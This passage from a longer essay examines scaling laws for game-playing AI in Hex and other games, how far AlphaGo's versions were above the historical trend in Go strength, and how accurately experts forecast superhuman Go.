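Each added row multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones also writes that each row multiplies the compute at which the rise begins by four and widens the gap between random and perfect play by 500 points, but the fitted parameters imply a factor of about two and an increase of 270 points. The parameters are probably right, since they roughly match the 2,000-point gap that Jones mentions for the 9×9 board. The figures in the text are also inconsistent with each other. If each row made the rise begin at four times the compute and end at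 seven times the compute, with a gain of 500 points per tenfold increase, the gap would widen by only about 120 points per row.

Players don't always beat each other in a consistent order, so Jones checked the result by rating every model only on its games against one top model. The curve kept its shape, but the incline steepened to 600 points per tenfold increase in compute, and perfect play needed nearly ten times more compute for each row added to the board, instead of seven. The smooth improvement therefore seems more certain than the exact numbers.

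Jones looked for spikes in ratings at particular amounts of compute, which might appear if a model suddenly learned a key idea, and found none. Paul Christiano pointed out to Jones that a simple lottery gives almost the same results. Each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice the compute wins two thirds of the time. Perhaps a Hex player has a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute, and the player that happens to find the better strategy wins. Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence, and that the smoothness may come from the simple rules of Hex.

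### When the curve is still flat

Smooth progress isn't always easy to forecast. Suppose someone in Jones's position can train models with at most one trillion operations and wants to know when this method will play 9×9 Hex well. She trains models with 10 billion, 100 billion and one trillion operations, and they all play at random, with a rating of −1,860. With no trend to extrapolate, she can't tell whether the method will never learn the game or will start improving at 3.7 trillion operations and play perfectly at 16,000 trillion.

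Somebody who looks only at results against a perfect player has to wait even longer to see improvement. On the fitted curve, a 9×9 model should score about 0.1% with 100 trillion operations, 3% with 1,000 trillion and 35% with 10,000 trillion.

With one trillion operations, the forecaster cannot reach even the start of the 9×9 curve, but she can follow the 3×3 and 4×4 boards from random to perfect play, because their thresholds are lower and their curves are shorter. She would see a slope of about 500 points per tenfold increase in operations. She would also find that perfect play takes 0.14 trillion operations on the 3×3 board and one trillion on the 4×4 board, about seven times as many. If each further row also multiplies the requirement by seven, perfect play on the 9×9 board needs 7⁵ trillion operations, or about 17,000 trillion.

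The forecaster's answer agrees with the table because both come from the same formula. Real boards may not keep to a constant factor, so Jones tested this by fitting the formula to only the small boards and comparing its predictions with the results on larger ones. The errors started small and shrank exponentially as Jones added boards to the fit. A long extrapolation still magnifies mistakes. If the forecaster had measured a factor of six or eight, she would have predicted about 8,000 or 33,000 trillion, half or twice the right amount. That error is tolerable because a factor of two is worth only about 150 rating points.

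This approach needs a series of smaller problems that follow the same formula as the big one. Go players can use a smaller board, but a smaller chessboard would need different pieces or a new starting position, so the same formula might not apply.

Some skills in a game have no easier version. Craftax is a computer game in which the player fights enemies and descends through a series of levels. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with up to 100 trillion operations hardly ever entered the dungeon on the second level, whatever the size of the network. With 300 trillion, they learned to do it. The dungeon's door is in the middle of a mountain, and the game has no easier door on which the researchers could have seen earlier progress.

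### Training longer or thinking longer

Jones also measured how far extra test-time compute can replace training. On the 9×9 board, Jones tested the same snapshots with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a model needed about 15 times less search to play equally well. A model that searches 64 positions would need only about four after ten times the training. Another tenfold increase would reduce the search to one position, the minimum.

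The size of this trade-off surprised Jones, who had expected the same improvement to take much less computation during play than during training. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions that may come up.

Developers can use the trade-off between training and search to look ahead. If they let today's network search 15 times as many positions, they see roughly how a network with ten times the training would play at normal speed. But each snapshot's rating levels off as its search grows, so they can't look arbitrarily far ahead. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) stress that this levelling off is an experimental finding, because the definition of Elo sets no upper limit on ratings. In Hex, however, perfect play does limit how high a rating can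 go.

A larger network can also be a disadvantage when time is short. Neumann and Gros gave Connect Four players with networks of different sizes the same amount of computation per move, so those with larger networks could examine fewer positions. Larger networks played better only up to a certain size, and that size was greater when the players had more computation per move.

### Connect Four, Pentago and Oware

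Neumann and Gros also repeated Jones's main experiment on two more games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they rotate a quarter of the board after every move and try to line up five. The researchers rated 1,326 AI players of Connect Four and 714 of Pentago. In both games, the best rating for a given amount of training compute rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, until the AI players came close to perfect play.

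They describe the line with γ, a player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model. γ equals 10^(Elo/400), so it is an exponential scale like Felten's ExpElo. A player's expected score is its γ divided by the sum of both players' γ values, which Fogelson and colleagues compare to a player's share of the tickets in a lottery with one winner. If γ is proportional to Cᵅ, where C is compute, a player gains 400α Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. Neumann and Gros found α = 0.55 for both games, or 220 Elo points. From Jones's data, they calculated an α of about 1.3 for Hex, or about 520 points.

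The trend was again a straight line, but with less than half the slope found for Hex. A Connect Four forecast that used the Hex slope would have been about 300 points too high after one tenfold increase and 600 after two. Neumann and Gros don't know why the slopes differ. The reason may be that the games are of different kinds, or that Jones made networks deeper as well as wider. Neumann and Gros expect that other training settings would also change their exponents.

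They found that the best network size grows as compute to the power of 0.62, so ten times the compute calls for a network about four times as large. If the same rule held for chess and Go, DeepMind's networks for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to 100 times too small for the compute used to train them. This is rather speculative, because DeepMind used another type of network on much larger games. A small network also has the advantage of running faster during play.

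In their third game, Oware, a board game about capturing seeds, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell abruptly. This was strange, because a large network can represent every strategy that a small one can. In 2022 Neumann and Gros suspected that the way they had encoded the board caused the drop.

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) later reported the same reversal in Checkers and proposed another cause, which is that a program meets some positions far more often than others during training. In Connect Four and Pentago, the common positions are openings, because games branch out from them. In Oware and Checkers, players remove pieces, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. The larger Oware networks judged these endings better than the smaller networks did, but judged the openings worse. The largest network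 learned the openings at first and then got worse at them. This is a bad trade because a search can solve most endings without the network's help, while a player who mishandles the opening may already be losing.

The researchers suggest that the networks retain what they learn about endings because the correct evaluations of those positions stay fixed throughout training, while those of openings shift as the program improves. This explains only part of the problem, because removing late positions from the training data didn't fix it. They also ruled out the simplest alternative, that the large networks had reached perfect play, because Oware players trained with other settings got higher ratings.

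A straight line through the results for small and medium networks would have predicted that the next size up played better, and nothing in those results suggested the reversal. Someone who already knew this theory might have predicted it from the rules of the game, because its games converge on a few final positions, unlike those of chess and Go. The reversal had less effect on the relation between compute and the strength of the best available player. Large networks were no longer among the best players, but the best Oware players still improved along a straight line, at 148 points per tenfold increase in compute.

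### Games with a score instead of an opponent

Board games provide a good measure of progress because players can always play each other. Many computer games have only one player and a score, which may not rise evenly with skill. In StarPilot, the player gets one point for each enemy ship shot down and ten for reaching the end of the level. It takes some skill to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more skill to average 15 or 20.

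Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, got round this by measuring performance in units of compute. (Reinforcement learning is training by reward, as with AlphaZero.) They define a player's "intrinsic performance" as the smallest training compute with which any model in the same family reaches the same average score. On this scale, the results in several games followed regular formulas in network size and length of training. But the scale can't be used to predict a score that no model has yet reached, because a score has no place on it until some model achieves that score.

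Forecasting requires a measure that itself improves regularly as compute grows, and Hilton and colleagues found two. In CoinRun, a game the player either wins or loses, the ratio of failures to successes fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3 with each tenfold increase in compute. In one-on-one matches of the battle game Dota 2, a rating similar to Elo rose regularly, except among the strongest players, where progress seemed to slow.

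The fits were good only when they excluded the start of each training run, usually the first 1/64. The best network size grew with compute at a similar rate on Dota 2 and on a simple exercise in reading handwritten digits, yet a network of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2. A forecaster who knows how quickly a method improves on one task can therefore still be very wrong about how much compute another task needs.

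In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind carried out the most direct test of such forecasts. To get Elo ratings for single-player games, they gave every model the same 1,024 levels of StarPilot or Craftax. For each pair of models, they counted a level as a win for the model with the higher score. They fitted a straight line to ratings from training runs of up to 10¹⁷ operations, then trained models with ten and a hundred times as many operations.

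| Game | Compute beyond the fitted range | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10 times | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| StarPilot | 100 times | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10 times | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 100 times | 2,267 | 2,186 |

The predictions at ten times the compute missed by about 40 points, one too high and one too low. At a hundred times the compute, both were about 80 points too high. A player with the predicted rating would score 61% against a player with the actual rating, so the forecasts were still quite good. Lines fitted to the average score did much worse in both games.

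The Craftax line may have been starting to flatten. The last tenfold increase in compute added only about 100 points to the best rating, compared with the line's 224. However, at the highest compute the researchers tried only the network size that their formula recommended, so a poor choice of settings could also explain the shortfall.

Craftax also had a reversal, at lower compute. A larger network beat a smaller one with 100 trillion operations, lost to it with 300 trillion, and won again with 1,000 trillion. Zheng and colleagues connect the loss with the door to the dungeon. Models first learned to fight, which brings rewards, but stopped when they learned to go for the dungeon, which brings more. Swapping one skill for another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller network had the advantage because it could play more games with the same compute. The researchers doubt that a single formula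 covers every game. An Elo forecast also can't replace a forecast of what the player will be able to do, since a rating of 1,393 in StarPilot doesn't correspond to any particular number of enemies destroyed.

These are the slopes from all six games, with the expected score they imply for a player against one with half its training compute:

| Game | Elo points per tenfold training compute | Expected score with twice the compute |
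|---|---|---|
| Hex | 510 | 71% |
| StarPilot | 241 | 60% |
| Craftax | 224 | 60% |
| Connect Four | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | 220 | 59% |
| Oware | 148 | 56% |

### New methods and bigger budgets

Each curve in this table shows one method with nearly fixed settings. A forecaster who has seen part of such a curve's rise can often predict performance over the next tenfold or hundredfold increase in computing power to within about 100 points. The curve can't be used to forecast performance after developers change the method.

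Recent chess programs have improved through changes in design and training. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) compares five rounds of AlphaZero-style training on a small budget. The fifth round took 2.5 days and produced a stronger player than the fourth, which took three. The paper credits the progress between rounds to changes in the network, how the program generated games, and training efficiency. *Chessformer* describes a network of 2.5 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that can outperform much larger ones because it encodes the board's squares better.

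*CHSM8* (2026) reports that the chess model of that name won matches against five others that had also learned by imitating existing games or texts and that play without search. It scored 72% against a model with 51 million parameters, 85% against one with 86 million and 87% against one with 2.8 billion, which is 13 times the size of CHSM8. Among these three opponents, the larger models did worse, so a forecaster who expected strength to increase with size would have ranked them in reverse order.

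We can't use a scaling law fitted to an old method to predict when someone will think of a new one, or how much it will help. For example, nobody could have plotted AlphaZero's curve before AlphaZero existed. The regressions across sixty years of chess programs include the effects of new methods, but only as part of an average.

Like the Deep Blue team's rule for speed and strength, the curves don't show when a project will reach a given strength. That depends on how much its owners are willing to spend. Going from random to perfect play on the 9×9 Hex board requires increasing compute about 4,400-fold. If computing power grew by 38% a year, as it did in the chess record, the climb would take 26 years, and the project's rating would rise by about 70 points a year. But the fastest of Jones's 9×9 training runs went from random to almost perfect play in about three hours on one graphics card.

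## How far above its trend was AlphaGo?

From about 2014, DeepMind brought a large budget to computer Go, until then a field of small projects. When AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, called the win a "large, sudden jump in strength". Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy and forecasting, quoted Diamond in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* and asked how large and sudden the jump was. He published the essay in March 2016, the day before AlphaGo's first game against Lee Sedol. DeepMind had not yet built AlphaGo's two strongest versions, so the essay covers only the start of the jump.

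### One stone a year

Until 2000, the winner of the Ing Cup, a tournament for Go programs, could play trainee professionals in their early teens, who were about 6 dan, for a prize that grew as the handicap shrank. Grace found that programs gained slightly less than a stone a year in these games, but unevenly. In one year the record fell from 17 handicap stones to 13, and in another three years it didn't improve. The handicaps went down two stones at a time, which makes the record look jumpier than the programs' progress probably was.

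A program that needs a 13-stone handicap against a 6-dan player plays at about 8 kyu. By 2011 a version of Zen, one of the leading programs, was ranked 5 dan on the KGS server while running on 26 processor cores. These two levels are twelve ranks and at least eleven years apart, so programs gained at most about one stone a year.

Go programs switched to Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, midway through this period. The early data are poor, so the average may hide a stall before 2006 and a burst afterwards. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, warned that programs seldom entered human tournaments before KGS and so had no ratings. Still, programs also improved by about a stone a year in Grace's KGS data for 2007 to 2012. The change of method had not moved progress far from its long-run rate, and a forecaster could reasonably have expected the same of the next one.

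Progress then slowed. Brundage noted that the highest rank of any program on KGS had risen more slowly in the years before AlphaGo. Handicap games against 9-dan professionals also suggest a slowdown. Zen beat Masaki Takemiya with a four-stone handicap in 2012, Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida with four stones in 2013, and Zen beat Koichi Kobayashi with three in March 2016. That is a gain of one stone in four years, though single games are weak evidence.

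The hardware behind such results also varied greatly. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots the results of games between people and leading programs, and lists the weaknesses of its data. The programs at one event in November 2014 ran on dual-core laptops, while AlphaGo ran on more than a thousand processors when it played Fan Hui eleven months later. A line through these points therefore reflects changes in hardware as well as progress in the programs.

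### The other neural-network programs

AlphaGo and Facebook's darkforest both used neural networks to play Go in 2015. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes darkforest, whose network learned from public collections of games, including one of about 170,000 games from KGS. Most earlier networks had learned to predict only the next move, while the better versions of darkforest learned to predict the next three.

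The new network predicted the human player's next move only slightly more often than an earlier network had, 57.1% of the time compared with 55.2%. But the best version of darkforest won 72.6% of its games against the open-source program Pachi at a demanding setting, while the earlier network had won 11%. Under the Elo formula, those scores are about 530 points apart, or more than two years of progress, so someone who followed only prediction accuracy would have missed most of the improvement.

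Three successive versions of darkforest without tree search reached about 1, 2 and 3 dan on KGS within months. A version that added tree search and ran on 44 graphics processors held a 5-dan rank, level with Zen and Crazy Stone. Running on 64 processors, it came third in the January 2016 KGS tournament, and Tian and Zhu say a time-management bug cost it first place. That same month, according to Brundage, an experimental version of Zen called Zen19X briefly played in the 7-dan range, reportedly because its author had added neural networks.

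Even 7 dan was only two ranks above Zen's level in 2011. At the long-run trend of one stone a year, Go programs should have gained four or five ranks since then. They had fallen behind that trend, and part of AlphaGo's jump brought them back to it.

### Four versions in two years

DeepMind published ratings for four versions of AlphaGo. A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is a chip that Google designed for neural networks.

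| Version | Main result | Elo rating | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | October 2015, 5–0 against Fan Hui | 3,144 | 1,202 ordinary and 176 graphics processors |
| Lee | March 2016, 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| Master | December 2016 to May 2017, 60–0 online and 3–0 against Ke Jie | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| Zero | October 2017, 89–11 against Master | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

On the same scale, Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, put Crazy Stone at about 1,900.

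The Fan version's networks had first learned from human games. For the Lee version, DeepMind made the networks larger and trained the one that judges positions on games AlphaGo had played against itself. Master had a new network design and learned mostly from its own games, though its training still started with human games.

Zero never trained on human games. It also used one network instead of two, took only the stones on the board as input, and no longer played quick random games to judge a position. Silver and Hassabis say all these differences helped, but they mostly credit the new learning algorithm for Zero's strength and efficiency. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), had a much smaller lead over its predecessor. It beat a version of Zero trained for three days by 60 games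 to 40, a difference of about 70 points.

The rating of the Lee version agrees well with its results against people. Brundage put Lee Sedol at around 3,500 on DeepMind's scale, and winning four games out of five implies a lead of about 240 points, which would put the Lee version at around 3,740. Five games can't determine a rating to within a hundred points, so the close agreement is partly luck.

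The later ratings have less support from human games. *truth from zero* (2017), a post on a computer science blog, puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players. At a 1,500-point gap, the world champion should win about one game in 5,600, a rate too low to check in a match. Zero's rating also comes from games between versions of AlphaGo, and such games tend to exaggerate differences in strength.

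Master's 60 online wins against professionals give a rough minimum for its rating lead over them. A player who wins 95% of the time has only about a 5% chance of winning 60 games in a row, so Master's true win rate was probably above 95%, which means a lead of at least 500 rating points. Almost all of the games allowed 20 or 30 seconds a move, which probably hurts people more than programs.

Which version first surpassed the best human is also debatable. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the date at 2017 rather than 2016. Master's three wins against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, don't prove that it was better than him, but Zero beat Master in 89 games out of 100. If Master could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, Zero should win more than half of its games against him. By this reckoning, programs took over thirty years to go from human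 beginner to superhuman play, and AlphaGo accounted for only the last part of that progress.

### What the extra hardware explains

Brundage argued that much of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs came from its hardware. DeepMind had run the same program on eight hardware configurations, with two seconds per move.

| Ordinary processors | Graphics processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
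| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

AlphaGo's largest configuration was rated nearly 1,000 points above its smallest, with no change in method. Brundage pointed out that the smallest was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and possibly no stronger than the newest Zen19X. Crazy Stone used no graphics processors, and apart from darkforest he could find no rival that used them or ran on more than about 36 ordinary processors. He proposed tracking programs by small teams on modest machines separately from programs by large teams on clusters. In his view, comparing the cluster version of AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes the two categories and makes the new methods look better than they were.

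The comparison is fair for the cluster, but the table supports him less than the 1,000-point total suggests. Adding a second graphics processor contributed 557 of those points. Going from 2 processors to 280 added only 430 more, or about 60 points per doubling. Grace reports tests from 2008 in which the Go programs MoGo and FatMan gained about 100 points per doubling, and less at higher levels.

With one graphics processor, AlphaGo's networks were probably too slow to keep up with its search. Tian and Zhu had the same problem with their own program, whose search could play 16,000 random games a second while four graphics processors evaluated only about 640 positions. AlphaGo's rating of 2,181 with one processor therefore seems a poor estimate of what its methods could do on an ordinary machine. With two graphics processors, still far less hardware than a cluster, it was more than 800 points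 stronger than Crazy Stone.

Brundage thought the best test would be to compare AlphaGo with Facebook's program on equal hardware, but Facebook's program had gone offline. The published figures allow a rough comparison. Facebook's program used 44 graphics processors and 13 seconds a move to reach the level of Crazy Stone. AlphaGo used eight graphics processors and two seconds a move to reach a rating about 1,000 points above Crazy Stone. AlphaGo had more ordinary processors, so the comparison is uneven, but graphics processors can't explain its lead because it had far fewer of them. Most of the lead must have come from AlphaGo's methods and training.

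For the match with Fan Hui, the correction for hardware is fairly small. Moving from eight graphics processors to 176 added 250 points, which is slightly more than one stone at DeepMind's rate of 230 points per stone.

Hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. Brundage also suggested that if a team had tried the same methods ten or twenty years later, the extra hardware might have taken the program from amateur to superhuman in one leap. Ten or twenty years earlier, the same methods would probably have fallen short of the best players. A jump can therefore grow while nobody is working on the problem, because hardware keeps improving and the next serious project gets the benefit all at once.

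### Team, data and training compute

Brundage also wanted to adjust for effort. He counted 15 to 20 people on the AlphaGo team, more than on any earlier Go program he knew of and closer in size to the Deep Blue team. Some of them, such as David Silver and Aja Huang, already had long experience with computer Go. When many excellent researchers work on a problem that few people had worked on, we should expect unusual progress. Brundage would have found the result more significant if DeepMind had simply got DQN, its existing program for Atari video games, to play Go equally well.

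He gave no figure for how many rating points a larger team is worth. Adjusting for team size makes the jump easier to explain, and perhaps easier to expect for someone who knew about the team, but it doesn't make the jump smaller. Someone who followed only the ratings of Go programs would have seen the same departure from the trend whatever the team's size.

Data was the third input on Brundage's list. AlphaGo learned from a large collection of KGS games, which he thought might account for some of its strength. He added that we might not know until DeepMind trained a version entirely by self-play. A year and a half later, Zero became stronger than AlphaGo without any human games, which settled most of that question. Tian and Zhu also trained their program on public KGS games, and it stayed at 5 dan. Access to human games therefore explains little of AlphaGo's lead.

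Training compute probably explains much more, at least for the later versions. Tian and Zhu trained a network on four graphics processors in about two weeks. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate its games and 64 more to train its network. Researchers studying training compute across AI systems found that their trend for record-setting systems fitted the data much better without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. One of the researchers leaned towards calling both systems off trend.

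The hardware used during matches, by contrast, shrank from 176 graphics processors to four TPUs between the Fan version and Zero, while the rating rose by 2,000 points. A network with more training needs less search to play equally well, as Jones found in Hex, so DeepMind had partly moved its computation from match play to training. Applying Brundage's first adjustment to Zero would therefore credit better methods with nearly all of the gain, including any part that came from extra training. Separating the effect of the new method from that of the bigger training budget would require training the Fan version's networks with Zero's budget.

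### Christiano's estimate

The most explicit attempt to estimate the size of the whole jump comes from a 2021 written discussion on forecasting AI between Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano expected AI to progress fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to become dangerous quite suddenly, thought AlphaGo should have surprised people with Christiano's view.

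Christiano first measured playing strength in stones. Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980, and he put the best programs of 2012 at 4 to 5 dan. About four years later, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 4 to 5 stones stronger than those programs. He attributed one of these stones to more computing power during play. By this measure, that version was roughly on trend. He also thought the version that beat the best humans was not far ahead of the trend, since professional ranks are much closer together than amateur ranks.

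He then said that this understated the jump. The first AlphaGo was a prototype that was still improving very quickly, so he thought DeepMind's final 2017 system was a fairer measure. He put it about 8 stones above the earlier AlphaGo. Adding the first 4 or 5 stones gives a gain of 12 or 13 stones in five years, when the trend would have added five. Christiano wrote that the system was 7 to 10 stones ahead of trend, attributed about three of those stones to computing power, and suggested that it was six years ahead of schedule. He lowered that estimate to about five years because he suspected that DeepMind's rating method exaggerated the margin.

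Later the same day he repeated the calculation in Elo points and got a larger answer:

1. The 2017 system was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012.
2. Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, so 3,200 points would normally take 16 years.
3. DeepMind and its rivals had taken five years, which put the system 11 years ahead of schedule.
4. At least two of those years came from better hardware during play, and games between related programs had inflated the top ratings.

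After these corrections, he thought 7 to 9 years sounded right. He then said his best guess, all things considered, was probably 10 years, and agreed that this was "a lot bigger than 5". He didn't explain why he settled on 10, when the corrections he had listed would leave no more than 9.

The two calculations differ partly because they assume different trends. DeepMind equates one stone with 230 Elo points, so a trend of one stone a year is 230 points a year, but the Elo calculation uses 200. At 230 points a year, the 3,200 points represent 14 years of progress instead of 16, and the system is nine years ahead of the trend before any corrections.

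Christiano's explanation for the jump was similar to Brundage's. He argued that very few people had invested in playing better Go, so anyone who did could make a lot of progress. He also pointed out that the first AlphaGo had taken far more engineering than any previous Go program.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky objected to measuring Go progress in handicap stones. He said Elo was the obvious measure, and asked what the history of chess would look like if measured in pawn handicaps. He worried that someone who converts a record into a less obvious unit may have searched in hindsight for a measure that makes everything seem predictable.

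Christiano answered that he was using "stone" only as a name for a fixed number of Elo points, the gap between neighbouring amateur ranks. He added that the chart showing progress of one stone a year dated from before AlphaGo, so nobody had chosen it with hindsight. Yudkowsky accepted the first point and didn't pursue the second.

DeepMind's own handicap figures suggest that he was right to ask. In May 2017 the company said that the Lee version could give the Fan version three stones and that Master was another three stones stronger. The 595-point rating gap between Fan and Lee converts to 2.6 stones, which is fairly close to DeepMind's figure, but the 1,119-point gap between Lee and Master converts to 4.9 stones, almost two more than DeepMind reported. Near the top of the scale, a real handicap stone was apparently worth about 370 Elo points.

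Even the handicap figures are uncertain. In March 2016 DeepMind claimed that the Lee version of AlphaGo was four stones stronger than the Fan version, and members of a Go forum discussed the claim in *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock* (2016). One strong amateur was impressed but unsure what the result meant in actual strength. Another objected that DeepMind's graph placed the highest amateur rank below the lowest professional one, and doubted that the new version could be much stronger than a top professional, since it had lost a game to Lee Sedol.

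Yudkowsky's other objection was about the gap between strong amateurs and the best professionals. Going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional seemed to him "a HELL of a leap for 4 years". He asked whether professional ranks are really close together in Elo, or only in handicap stones.

How early AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol depends on whether the trend is measured in handicap stones or Elo points. Programs in 2012 and 2013 beat 9-dan professionals with a four-stone handicap. If they were four stones behind the best players and gaining one a year, they would have caught up in 2016 or 2017, so AlphaGo was on time. In Elo, Lee Sedol was at 3,500, about 1,600 points above Crazy Stone. Gaining 200 points a year from 2012, programs would have closed that gap in 2020, so AlphaGo was four years early.

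The four-stone figure is probably too low. It rests on one game each against Takemiya and Ishida, who had won their biggest titles decades earlier. Games between related programs may have exaggerated the rating differences behind the Elo figure. Neither end of this range would surprise me, but the Elo figure has the advantage of measuring the programs and the people on the scale DeepMind used to record all the later progress. Christiano conceded that he had understated how much of the gap lay between the programs of 2012 and Lee Sedol.

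Yudkowsky also doubted the starting point, because programs might have earned their 5 dan rank under special conditions, such as fast games. He was right about at least one program, Zen, which earned the rank in games with 15 seconds a move. If the programs of 2012 were weaker than 5 dan against people with time to think, the leap to professional strength was larger than it appears from the ranks. But this hardly affects Christiano's calculation in Elo points, because DeepMind measured the gap between AlphaGo and the older programs by playing them against each other.

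Yudkowsky was surprised by the claim that the 2017 system had gained eight stones over the earlier AlphaGo. He wouldn't have been shocked if even a perfect player couldn't give Lee Sedol nine stones and win. DeepMind's handicap figures put Master six stones above the Fan version, while the two versions' ratings convert to a gap of seven and a half. The six-stone figure leaves less room for improvement above the best humans than the converted ratings suggest, but it is still six years of ordinary progress in a little over a year and a half.

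### From two years to fourteen

The next table applies Christiano's Elo method to every version, starting from Crazy Stone's rating of 1,900 and without correcting for hardware. The first two columns of results treat 1,900 as the level programs had reached in 2012, as Christiano did. The last column treats it as the best level anyone outside DeepMind had achieved in 2015.

| Version | Points above Crazy Stone | Years ahead, from 2012 at 200 a year | Years ahead, from 2012 at 230 a year | Years ahead, from 2015 at 200 a year |
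|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | 1,240 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Lee | 1,840 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Master | 2,960 | 10 | 8 | 13 |
| Zero | 3,290 | 11 | 9 | 14 |

How far AlphaGo was above its trend depends mostly on which version is measured. Brundage wrote in early 2016 that the win over Fan Hui was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule, which is consistent with the first row of the table. Christiano's estimate of ten years is for a version that didn't exist until 2017.

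Measuring from 2015 instead of 2012 adds three years to every version of the estimate, and the choice depends on how one treats the slowdown. A forecaster who believed in the long-run trend would have expected programs to gain about 600 points between those years, so AlphaGo had to gain that much just to be on schedule. A forecaster who started from the best program of 2015 would have had a lower baseline, so any gain would have looked more sudden. If she had also lowered her estimate of the yearly rate because of the slow years, the jump would have looked even larger.

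The later figures are smaller if we don't trust the top ratings. Master's online wins support a lead of at least 500 points over professionals rated about 3,500. That minimum would put Master 2,100 points above Crazy Stone, and between five and six years ahead of the trend from 2012. Subtracting Christiano's two years for hardware leaves three or four years. This is a cautious lower estimate, because a program that never loses could be much stronger than its games can show.

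AI Impacts' method gives different results again because it measures each version against the one before. At 200 points a year, the Fan version was about six years ahead of the trend from Crazy Stone. Measured the same way, the Lee version was two or three years ahead of the trend from the Fan version, Master about five years ahead, and Zero about one. None of these leads reaches the ten-year threshold. AI Impacts also switches to a steeper trend after two quick advances, which would make the leads of Master and Zero even smaller.

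If DeepMind had held no matches and published no papers between 2015 and October 2017, the same research would have appeared on the chart as a single advance of about 14 years.

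## Who forecast AlphaGo correctly, and from what information?

DeepMind beat Fan Hui in October 2015 but kept the win secret until Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced it in *AlphaGo* on 27 January 2016. Outsiders who made forecasts before that day therefore didn't know how strong the program was. Most of what we know about these forecasts comes from an essay by Brundage, who collected several of them, though not as a random sample. He knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on computer Go, and he thought people who said the win came a decade early were relying on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls".

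### Forecasts made before the announcement

In the best-known forecast, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in 2014 that programs might need another ten years to beat the best human players. The same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that amateur programs had been improving by about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade at that rate.

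Others expected it sooner. Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend of computer Go as it stood in 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake people in four years. Brundage takes this forecast from "Supercomputer Go", a document on the US Go Association's website. Early in 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. In the conference talk *Computer Go Research*, Müller (2015) quotes the games researcher Simon Lucas as expecting a win over top players in less than ten years. Müller added that such a match might never take place, and gave shogi and Chinese chess as examples.

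Go players also left dated forecasts on an internet forum. In June 2011, a player replying to yoyoma in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away. In March 2012, another replying to Althofer in *Provocative Question* thought it would take at least about five years. The largest set of forecasts came from a poll by phillip1882 (2015), *when do you think computers 9 dan?*, which received 21 votes. Three people chose 2020, eight 2025, six 2030 and four 2035 or later. The earliest option was 2020, so nobody could vote for 2016.

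The table compares all these forecasts with March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

| Made in | Forecaster | Basis | Expected date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Yamashita | Trend in program strength | 2015 | 1 year too early |
| June 2011 | Forum member | Zen's recent progress | About 2021 | 5 years too late |
| March 2012 | Forum member | Judgement | 2017 or later | At least 1 year too late |
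| 2014 | Coulom | Judgement | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
| 2014 | Bostrom | One dan a year | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
| Early 2015 | Bowling | Judgement | By early 2020 | None |
| June 2015 | 21 forum voters | Mixed | 2025 (median) | 9 years too late |
| 2015 | Lucas | Judgement | Before 2025 | None |

Bowling and Lucas gave only upper limits, which are easier to get right than dates. Bowling's is more impressive because it allowed only half as much time. But he gave it in conversation, and Brundage published it after the Fan Hui result, in an essay arguing that people shouldn't have been so surprised. Someone making that argument may well remember the optimists better than the pessimists. However, Brundage says he and others had disputed Coulom's forecast on Twitter well before the announcement.

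Yamashita and Bostrom both extended a trend in the strength of Go programs, but the dates they predicted are nine years apart.

### How far away was the champion?

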